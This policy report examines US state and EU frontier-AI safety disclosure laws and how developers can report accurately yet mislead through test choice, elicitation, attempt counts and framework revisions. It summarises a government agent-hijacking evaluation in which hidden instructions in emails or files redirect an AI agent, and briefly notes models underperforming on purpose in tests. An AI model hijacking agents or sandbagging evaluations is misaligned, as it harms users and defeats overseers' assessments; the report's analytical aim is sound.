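# Designing AI safety disclosures that resist strategic compliance: evidence from financial and environmental reporting

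## What must AI developers disclose about safety, and what is strategic compliance?

In an AI safety disclosure, a company that builds advanced AI models tells the public or a regulator how it tests those models for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them. Several large developers began doing this voluntarily, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since required it by law. In all four places, the company still chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes up the results. It can therefore engage in strategic compliance, which means submitting every document the law requires while revealing little about the model. Researchers have studied versions of this behavior in company accounts and pollution reports for decades.

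### The tests and the documents

The laws apply to frontier models, which Michelle Lopes Maldonado describes in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) as the few general-purpose models advanced enough to cause exceptionally large-scale harm, such as killing many people or destroying a billion dollars' worth of property. Legislators need something easier to measure, so all three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later rounds, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's threshold is one-tenth of that, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

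The states are concerned with "catastrophic risk". *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

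Developers run capability evaluations to find out whether a model could help with such a weapon, because nobody can tell this from the model's internal numbers. They give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and score its attempts. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything the model can do. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that testers can accurately measure the full range that someone could likely attain. Testers might write better prompts, give the model tools, train it further or let it try again.

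Suppose a model can break into the practice network in one attempt out of ten. Testers who allow a single attempt will most likely record a failure. If they allow ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Both results are accurate, but readers usually need the second because a real attacker can keep trying.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently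 reduce the risk.

A model report gives the test results and safeguards for one model. Developers often call it a system card or model card, and the state laws call it a transparency report. In July 2025 OpenAI published one for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as "High" as a precaution and switched on the matching safeguards. Readers of that system card would also need the framework to know what the biology tests were meant to decide.

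### Who must publish or file what

California came first. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported, and the other two states copied its structure. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have yearly revenues above $500 million. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Each developer sets its own thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

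Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a model report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report can be a page of basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe and justify the redaction. Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Developers must report critical safety incidents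 to the same office.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its present form from the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repeats much of California's SB 53 word for word. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A few of its disclosure rules differ from California's. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Developers send their confidential summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and need its agreement for any schedule other than quarterly. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts, and the office may consider further reporting requirements by regulation.

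The third state law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. It requires the same framework, model report and confidential summaries, and an ownership statement like New York's. The summaries in the model report must be machine-readable. The law's main addition is a yearly audit. A large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance and must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York legislators had passed a similar audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. *Show Your Work* also gives 6 July 2026 as the date Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law.

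John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), groups the three state laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The statutes fit this grouping, with the Illinois audit as the main exception.

In the EU, most of the detail goes to the regulator. The AI Act imposes the duties, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show they meet them. According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. A company that signs up gives its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, within five business days of approving it. It normally supplies a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, and updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months unless little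 has changed.

The contents go well beyond what the states require. Samwald and colleagues call for all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models), a description of how testers elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also explain why it judges the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. Signatories publish only summarised versions for the public, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. In California, the public is entitled to a summary of the results, but the state does not routinely receive them in full. In the EU, officials in Brussels receive the results, but the public may see nothing.

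The duties start on different dates. The table's Illinois dates come from the statute and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its EU dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) and, for older models, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

| Law | Duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, model reports, confidential summaries | 1 January 2026 |
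| New York RAISE Act | Framework, model reports, confidential summaries, ownership statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Model reports, confidential summaries, ownership statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, yearly audit | 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties for newly released general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Duties for models already on the market | Enforcement from 2027 |

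The Illinois statute gives no separate start date for model reports, so they appear to fall due when the law takes effect. If so, during 2027 a large developer would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. The framework the developer already publishes for California should serve this purpose.

Congress has passed no federal counterpart. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that the administration, which wants light regulation, might veto any bill from the newly elected Congress. One proposal, the Great American AI Act, would set federal safety rules and override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework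 yet proposed, but thought the override made the bill, as written, worse than nothing.

### What counts as strategic compliance

Strategic compliance means meeting the wording of a disclosure duty while defeating its purpose, usually without a false statement. In the practice network example, a developer that knows its model can break in but reports that it cannot is lying. If it releases the model without a report, that is plain non-compliance. If an unnoticed fault in the test software kept the model from getting a fair try, the developer has made an honest error. A strategic complier gives the model one attempt without tools, expecting it to fail, and reports the failure accurately.

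The state laws penalise large developers that fail to publish a report. They also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. They deal less clearly with a weak test that is reported accurately. A true statement that omits the one test a reader needed might count as "misleading", but SB 53's wording does not settle how far the term extends. Strategic compliance is also hard to prove, because a strategic complier's report can be identical to that of a careful team that lacked the time or skill to test better. The difference lies in what the developer knew and intended, which a single report rarely reveals. Outsiders usually need more evidence, such as a second measurement of the same model or a pattern across many firms' reports.

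Writing a document to fit the law is not in itself suspect. Crowell & Moring describe a "Frontier Governance Framework" that its issuer designed expressly to align with the three state laws, which is just what legislators would hope for. The trouble starts when the fit is only verbal, and this happens in three main ways:

- **Selective evaluations:** the developer runs or publishes the tests on which its model looks safe and leaves out the others.
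- **Weak elicitation:** testers make so little effort to draw out the model's abilities that the score falls well below what a determined user could achieve.
- **Vague thresholds:** the developer words the trigger for stronger safeguards so loosely that almost no result would clearly cross it.

The state laws leave room for all of these, partly by design. SB 53 asks for summaries of assessments that the developer conducted under its own framework, so a company with a narrow framework has less to summarise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this approach on the grounds that companies hold much of the technical expertise. The law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The companies' reports are supposed to inform later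 policy. Bailey likewise considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but if legislators will draft the next law from these disclosures, a thin report misleads them as well as the public.

Developers would have ordinary commercial motives for strategic compliance. The model report is due by release day, so a developer that finds a worrying result in the final week must either delay the product or stop investigating. A company that tests hard can also make its model look more dangerous than a rival's that got a lighter test, and customers cannot easily tell whether the difference lies in the models or the testing. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, which discourages precise promises because they are easier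 to break than vague ones. A published finding that a model could assist an attack might also help a future plaintiff argue that the company knew of the risk. These are inferences from incentives, and other incentives discourage strategic compliance. A company that regulators catch gaming its tests could lose considerable trust, and the major developers were publishing frameworks before any of these laws required it.

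Financial and environmental reporting offer a much longer record of firms under similar pressures. The law firm Akerman calls the Illinois approach loosely analogous to federal securities law, because the state makes developers publish and leaves the public and others to judge which models are good or bad. Pollution reporting is often similar, with plants measuring or estimating their own emissions. In both fields the firm knows more than its readers and gains from a favourable report. Both are useful as evidence because outsiders could later check some of the reports. Investigators reopened company accounts after a collapse, and researchers compared reported emissions with readings from independent monitors. They could then estimate how often firms had misreported and whether a change in the rules had any effect.

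The comparison with financial and environmental reporting has limits. A dollar and a tonne of sulphur dioxide are fixed units, while two AI developers can mean quite different things by "meaningful help to a novice". AI models are also harder to check because they change every few months. An inspector can still measure a factory's chimney next year, but a developer may replace a model before an outside team has properly tested it.

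## How can an accurate safety report still mislead?

The score in a safety report depends on both the model and how the developer tested it. The developer chooses the tests, the version of the model, whether its safeguards stay on, and how many attempts, which tools and how much computing power to allow. The developer also chooses which people to compare the model with and how to word the result. With each choice, the developer can make the model look less dangerous without writing anything false. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a "harm rate" depends on more than the model. The rate changes if testers change their method or scoring rule, even when the model stays the same.

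### Which tests, and which model

A developer can lower a score by making the test harder. To test its o3 model, OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA, a public multiple-choice test, as open-ended questions to make it "harder and more realistic". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) accept in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders cannot understand the changes unless the developer documents them well. Anyone who compared o3's score with older multiple-choice results would probably underestimate the model.

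A test can also be too small to find the harm. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, and testers try 520 prompts, the size of a public set called AdvBench. The chance that they see no dangerous answers is 0.999^520, or about 59%. For a model that gives dangerous answers half as often, the chance is about 77%. The developer can truthfully report that testers found no dangerous answers in both cases, so the report tells readers very little about which model was tested. In Kaur's terms, the result shifts the odds towards the safer model by a factor of only 1.3. If both harm rates were ten times higher, the same result would shift the odds by a factor of about 14. Finding no dangerous answers in 520 prompts is therefore good evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare, catastrophic ones.

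The quality of test prompts can matter more than their number. Some security tests measure "hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes such a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British testers then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. A report limited to the existing attacks could have accurately given the 11% figure without revealing this weakness.

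Kaur calculates that one failed attempt by skilled attackers can provide about as much evidence as 4,400 clean answers to routine prompts at the one-in-1,000 harm rate. This assumes the attackers would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one.

The model in the report may also differ from the one customers get. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and test results from an early one can be out of date by release day. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), written mostly by staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one case. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of its Mythos Preview model, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. An accurate report on the older checkpoint alone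 would not have shown this capability.

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If testers leave them on, a low score may mean either that the model was unable to help or that it refused, and users can sometimes get around a refusal. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, tested four models for both knowledge and compliance. They estimated knowledge with about 400 chemistry questions, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. They then asked the same models 39 openly dangerous chemistry questions and counted how often each complied.

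OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests, so they looked about equally safe. But o1 scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, while Gemini scored about 45%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored about as well as o1 on those questions but complied with half of the requests. Bowen and colleagues warn that these results are illustrations rather than firm safety verdicts, and 39 questions is a small sample. Still, a reader who saw only the refusal rates could not tell that o1 was the more worrying model if somebody broke its safeguards.

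Few of the company reports that Bowen and colleagues reviewed showed both what a model can do without safeguards and how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, although customers could remove them by retraining the model on data of their choice. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not report how often that version still refused. OpenAI's report on o1 gave detailed results of both kinds. Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal results matter even when a model is not capable of anything dangerous, because the next model may be.

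### How many attempts

Suppose a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model "succeeds at least 50% of the time" at breaking into a practice network. The framework does not mention how many attempts the model gets. On any single attempt the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^k:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Against the 50% threshold |
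|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Below |
| 2 | 51% | Above |
| 5 | 83% | Above |
| 10 | 97% | Above |

The developer can truthfully report that the model succeeded in 30% of attempts, which is below the threshold, or that it succeeded 97% of the time when given ten attempts, which is well above it. Allowing a second attempt is enough to put the model over the threshold. A developer that sets the number of attempts after seeing the results can therefore choose which conclusion to report.

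Published reports differ in how many attempts they give a model to solve a task. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini counted success within 12 attempts and Anthropic's on Claude 3.7 Sonnet within 30. A joint report on o1 by the British and American government institutes used 10. OpenAI estimated its 12-attempt figure from 16 runs of each task. If a model solves a task in just one of those 16 runs, its single-attempt score is about 6%, but its 12-attempt score is 75%, because 12 runs picked at random from the 16 have a 12/16 chance of including the success.

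The formula works for a single task with a steady success rate, but it overstates the danger when applied to an average across many tasks. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the average success rate across five kinds of attack rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance each time, the rate after 25 attempts would be practically 100%. It was lower because the attacks were not equally hard, and repetition helps little with one that almost never works. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest will still score 30% after a thousand attempts.

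Results from repeated attempts are realistic only if a real attacker could also keep trying. Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks that an intruder can restart freely, such as reverse-engineering a program on his own computer, from attacks that change the target. A login page may lock the account after a few failures, in which case the one-attempt figure is more accurate. Repeated attempts also help more when the attacker can tell whether each one worked. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Hackers usually find out at once whether they have gained access, but someone following a model's laboratory advice may need weeks and expensive equipment to find out whether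 it was any good.

### Tools and computing effort

AI agents work through long tasks by writing out their reasoning, running commands and reading the results. Testers measure this work in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and most tests stop after a fixed number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much higher token limits than usual. The table shows the average gain on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

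| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
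| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The HealthBench result suggests that extra effort sometimes brings almost no improvement. By contrast, the gains on the two computing benchmarks were small because their usual budgets were already large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%.

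The token budget for a test has a large effect on measured capability in cybersecurity, which the state laws cover. AISI measured hacking tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimated the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped its tests at 10 million tokens could have accurately reported that its model never completed the attack.

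Cost only partly justifies testing a model with a small token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the testing company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, so the expense comes from running many tasks many times. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so later gains cost far more than early ones. Testers must stop somewhere, but they can publish the whole curve of success against budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, readers can see that the final score understates what the model can do.

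Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. A developer that keeps last year's budget limit can therefore report that its new model scored only slightly higher than its predecessor, even though the gap would be much wider with a larger budget. It could defend the old limit as the fairest way to compare the two.

Testers also choose the software around the model, including its tools, its instructions and how it divides up its work. Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a freely available model, on puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. They tried five ways an attacker could improve the system without outside help: repeated attempts, longer attempts, letting the model rewrite its own instructions, training it on its own successes, and letting it redesign its own workflow. With only eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, they raised the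 score by more than 40% relative to the starting point. In the system cards they compared, developers had tried only repeated attempts.

Giving a model more tools does not always make its test score more accurate. When CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on hacking puzzles from a public set, it found three cases where the model had looked up a solution online. This makes the model seem more dangerous, since the solution for a real target will not be posted on the web. Testers therefore have a good reason to cut off internet access, but doing so also removes a tool that real attackers would use.

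Some frameworks promise a serious effort without specifying what it will involve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a score of 75% to one framework's commitment to "concerted efforts at capability elicitation", matched to the resources of likely attackers, because the framework named several techniques. But the developer did not say what resources it assumed attackers would have or how much computing power would go into further training, so it could keep this promise with a very large effort or quite a small one.

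### The comparison and the wording

A raw score is hard to interpret without a human comparison, and the developer's choice of comparison group can make a model look less dangerous. If the developer compares the model with leading specialists, a model that outperforms most trained biologists can still "fall short of expert level". If the comparison is with people who already have a search engine and another chatbot, the new model's extra help looks small. Either comparison can be reasonable, depending on which attackers the developer is considering. According to McCaslin and colleagues, however, model reports sometimes call a score "above human average" without saying who the humans were, or give no human comparison where one would be highly relevant.

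OpenAI's report on o3 included an expert comparison, but its conclusion was still hard to follow. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of its "High" threshold for biology, which concerns help for novices. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on three of the four biology tests and neared the limit of what the fourth could measure. OpenAI may have had a sound reason for not saying that its models had reached the threshold, since a model that answers questions about laboratory procedures better than an expert might still be unable to coach a beginner through them. But OpenAI did not explain how it reached its conclusion or what result would have changed it. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the same complaint about Anthropic and Google DeepMind, arguing that the companies'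 results often look strong and that they usually do not explain why those results indicate safety.

Meta's account of its Llama 3.1 model was even vaguer. Its public statement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was one sentence, in which the company reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues could not tell from this whether the safeguards had been on during testing. The sentence also leaves "meaningful" undefined, and a developer that had barely tested for these risks could truthfully have written it.

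An average can obscure important results. CAISI's five hijacking tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and the average success rate was 57%. That figure doesn't show that attacks often succeeded in running a malicious program, which could open the way to many other attacks, or that the theft rarely succeeded but would do great damage.

### Testing many times and publishing once

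A developer can also repeat a test and publish only the result it likes. The clearest evidence of AI companies doing something similar comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Many journalists and companies treated the resulting ranking as the standard measure of which model was best.

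The researchers combined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few companies enter several unnamed variants of a model at once and publish only the score they preferred, which it had never stated as a policy. From January to March 2025, the researchers counted ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one the public could use.

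Publishing only the highest score from several variants of a model pushes the reported score up even if the variants are equally good. Each score rests on a limited number of votes, so the highest has probably benefited more from luck than the rest. Singh and colleagues checked this by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce this gap, and a company could have published only the higher score. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper gives conflicting results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.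 The live trial is better evidence than the simulation, although it was small.

Private testing also gave the favored companies more data. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the contests, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. They also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired. This made the ranking less reliable, because the statistical method depends on a well-connected set of contests.

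Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to, say, three private variants at a time.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so none of this shows that a company hid a dangerous result. But the same statistical problem applies to safety tests, where a developer would want the lowest score. Suppose a test has 50 tasks and the model has an independent 30% chance of scoring a point on each. If the developer runs the whole test five times and publishes only the lowest score, the published figure will be genuine but will average about 23%. Outsiders would also find the practice harder to detect in safety tests, because most take place inside the company, whereas Singh and colleagues could collect Chatbot Arena records from a public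 website.

Choosing the variant that appears less dangerous is good practice if the difference is real and the developer releases that variant. The report misleads if the difference was due to chance or if the developer releases a different variant.

### Why readers cannot tell

Developers can produce equally uninformative reports in good faith. McCaslin and colleagues describe teams under intense time pressure from commercial schedules, which makes mistakes more likely. The methods are also immature. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that techniques often work on one model or task and not on another. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an older example. Asking a model to reason step by step usually improves its answers, but it often made those of Google's PaLM model worse, so testers who followed the usual advice would have underrated PaLM. The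 model itself may also perform below its ability in a test. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) urge testers to plan for this possibility.

Developers can responsibly withhold some details from a safety report. A prompt that draws weapons advice out of a model would also help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave such details out. They suggest that developers instead show them to an independent body and publish a statement from it.

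These explanations are hard to check from outside. A company under time pressure usually set its own release date, and outsiders can't tell whether a redacted paragraph hides dangerous instructions or an embarrassing score. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to draw it out, or the safeguards may have suppressed it. AI Lab Watch argues that companies fail to draw out their models' full abilities and share too little for outsiders to judge how badly. Knowing who did the testing and on what terms would help, but most of the evaluation reports examined in *Audit Cards* (2025) omitted the evaluators' access to the model and their conflicts of interest.

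*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds. For 96.5% of the model and test combinations, the published record lacked at least one basic setting that a reader would need to reproduce the score. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Readers can seldom compare sources to make up for this, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

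## How fully have AI developers disclosed so far?

Large AI developers publish many safety documents, but researchers who have studied them systematically find that companies describe their general approach at length and leave out many of the details an outsider would need to check it. Most of this research covers safety frameworks and training data. The evidence is thinner on the model reports that developers now issue under SB 53 or file under the EU Code, because nobody appears to have published a systematic assessment of them.

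### How much companies reveal

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies three times on how open they are about their data, computing power, models and users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest mark so far, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

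Part of the fall comes from changes in method. The researchers rewrote the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures willingness to cooperate. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the top three scorers.

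Companies did better on safety testing than on training data. Most reported tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. IBM's result suggests that a company can publish most of this information, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, and companies that sell to businesses tend to be more open.

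Documentation is even more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models and found that 498 had a model card and 376 had fields about safety. Many of the safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test. The researchers counted keywords rather than judging quality, so probably fewer than 376 cards contain useful safety information.

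### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

These marks are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades to develop its practices, and AI companies are planning for abilities their models do not yet have. It is fairer to compare AI companies with what others in the field already promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculates that copying the best existing commitment on every criterion would earn a company 54%, three times the median.

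The difference was largest for governance, where the best existing commitments add up to 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could make many of the missing commitments without any scientific advance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also avoided firm commitments on major decisions such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". If a company promises only to consider a pause, outsiders can rarely show that it broke the promise.

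The scores apply to the documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers also gave credit for making a commitment, regardless of its quality, and some of them had helped write the proposal that the criteria came from. But they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgment it disputes.

### How the promises change

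A published promise is of limited use if the company can drop it without readers noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and any explanations they had published for their revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, counting any statement that committed a company to a practice, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

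Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or trigger, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Meta, for example, used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It now allows release with safeguards and disclosed this in its changelog, so Zhu classed the change as announced. Microsoft switched from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve. Zhu classed this as partially announced because Microsoft's changelog described it only as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without disclosing that the discussions would be less frequent. OpenAI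 had promised to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In the next version of its framework, it kept only an optional clause on third-party evaluation. Zhu classed this change as silent because none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covers it.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculated it in two ways:

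- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (118 of 392). xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

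| Revision | Company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised list | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised list | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised list | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised list | 81 | 67% | 42% |
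| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemised list | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Lists did slightly better than prose, with strict rates of 61% and 70%, but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be due to chance. Long explanations did not seem to help much. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and explained in detail why it was giving up its promise to pause on its own, but it did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

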